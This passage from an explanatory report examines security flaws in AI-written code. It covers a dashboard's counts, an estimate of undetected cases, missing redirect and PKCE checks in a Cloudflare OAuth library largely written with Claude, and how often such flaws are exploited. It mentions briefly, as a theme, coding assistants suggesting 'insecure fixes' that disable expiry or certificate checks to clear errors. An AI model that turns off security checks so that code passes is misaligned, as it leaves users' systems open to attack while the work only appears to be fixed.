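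The rise from six to 35 also has more than one possible cause. Assistants were writing more code, and Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had made over 4% of the previous month's public commits on GitHub. A single project can have a large effect on the count too. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, accounted for about 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten newest entries on the dashboard.

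Counts for later months would be even harder to compare with March. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organizations published around 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. When people find more flaws of every kind, they will also find more in AI-written code, even if assistants aren't introducing more than before.

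### How many entries involve missing checks

The dashboard gives no breakdown by type of fault, so the number of entries that involve a missing or disabled login, token or certificate check is unknown. Its ten newest entries, as of March 24, include three in which a program failed to control access properly:

- MyTube let people who had not signed in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password.
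- OpenClaw compared a list of permitted user IDs with display names, which users can change. An attacker could get in by choosing a permitted ID as a display name.
- Another part of OpenClaw let everyone in when the list of permitted users was empty.

A fourth entry is for a program called qui, which trusted requests from any website. This resembles the loosened browser check that Rashidi found in both human and AI code, but the entry doesn't include a reason for the flaw. None of the ten entries involves an expiry check or a TLS certificate check.

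### The estimate of 400 to 700 cases

Zhao estimated that the true number of cases was five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. The estimate draws on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories. According to Zhao, its developers rely heavily on vibe coding (accepting an assistant's code with little or no review). They have removed most of the AI tools' signatures, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases.

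If AI-written code caused all 300 of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, the true number for that project would be 15 times the confirmed number. If it caused between a third and two thirds of them, the multiple would be five to ten. Applying that multiple to other projects assumes that their developers hide the use of AI to a similar extent, but many developers leave the signatures of AI tools in place. The true total is very likely above 78, but the size of the multiple is an educated guess.

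### Two missing checks in Cloudflare's login library

One documented case involves a library that the internet company Cloudflare published in 2025 for building OAuth servers, which let apps use someone's account. The README, as quoted by the Hacker News user gregorywegory, describes the library as "largely written with the help of Claude" and "thoroughly reviewed by Cloudflare engineers".

When a user approves an app, an OAuth server sends the user's browser back to the app with a login code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The request that starts this process includes the return address, and the server has to check that the app has registered it. Otherwise an attacker can substitute another address and receive the code.

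Cloudflare's library did not make this check at the start, according to OSV's advisory *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (May 1, 2025). It checked the address only later, when the app exchanged the code for a token, and the advisory describes that check as much less important. An attacker who lured a victim to a malicious website might have been able to impersonate them, but only if the victim had approved an app before and the server approved repeat requests automatically. The advisory rates the severity as medium.

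A second advisory from the same day, OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), describes a way to make the server skip PKCE, the safeguard against stolen login codes. Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5. The flawed code had been published, but Cloudflare's package page described the library as "very new, prerelease software".

The human reviewers could have caught the missing address check. In a note in the first advisory, the library's author says he knew about the requirement, thought about it a lot while designing the library, and then forgot to make sure the check was in the code. A simple test that sent a request with an unregistered address and checked that the server refused it would have found the fault. Claude might also have found it in a security review, since the models in *Broken by Default* recognized most of their own vulnerable programs when asked. The advisory does not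 mention whether anyone asked Claude for one.

The library lacked a basic check even though its author, Kenton Varda, called the project "a pretty ideal use case" because it implemented a well-known standard on a well-known platform (Willison, 2025). Varda estimated that writing the library by hand would have taken weeks or even months.

There is no sign that anyone removed a check to clear an error, so neither flaw is an insecure fix. The missing address check is more like the missing name check in the Java programs, which work normally without it. The first advisory calls the missing address check a well-known, basic mistake. That fits the view that assistants repeat human errors, but it isn't evidence that Claude makes this mistake more often than people do.

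### Why ChatGPT leaves so few traces

If a programmer copies the line that turns off the expiry check from a ChatGPT conversation and commits it, the commit has the programmer's name on it and no sign of ChatGPT. The Radar's list of 40 tools includes OpenAI's Codex but not ChatGPT, and none of the seven tools named in the dashboard's chart is from OpenAI. The Radar therefore provides almost no evidence about suggestions made in a chat window.

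It is also a poor guide to which tool is safest. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code appears most often mainly because it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's in-editor suggestions leave no trace. Other signs of AI use can be misleading. Some projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, but *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that such a file does not prove that an agent wrote any particular line.

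The Radar would miss many insecure fixes because it covers only vulnerabilities made public along with their patches. Login systems are often private code, and a company that finds a disabled expiry check on its own server can turn the check back on without publishing an advisory.

Missing checks are also hard to trace, because `git blame` works only on lines that exist. If a fix only adds a check, it changes no faulty line that an investigator could trace to a commit. The investigator has to work out from the surrounding code who should have written the check.

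According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (April 2026), the lab is building models to recognize AI-written code from its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors. This may work for whole files, but a single setting such as `verify=False` looks the same whether a person or an assistant wrote it. People make this mistake too, so proof that an assistant wrote the line would not show that the programmer would have avoided it alone.

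### Whether attackers have used these flaws

Zhao told Georgia Tech that the vulnerabilities the lab had found "lead to breaches", but the article does not name one. Cloudflare's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), the official record of the missing address check, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on the day the advisory came out, so it does not cover any later exploitation.

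Attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Fourteen of them (1.3%) had confirmed attacks, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall. That rate is for flaws AI helped to find, rather than flaws it wrote. If it also applied to the Radar's 78 entries, the expected number of confirmed attacks would be about one, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. For 400 to 700 cases, the expected number would be between five and nine.

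Attacks that rely on a disabled expiry check may also be unusually hard to notice, because a thief using an old stolen token looks much like the token's owner in the server's records. The company may discover the attack without ever learning that an expiry check would have stopped it, or that an assistant suggested the line that turned the check off.
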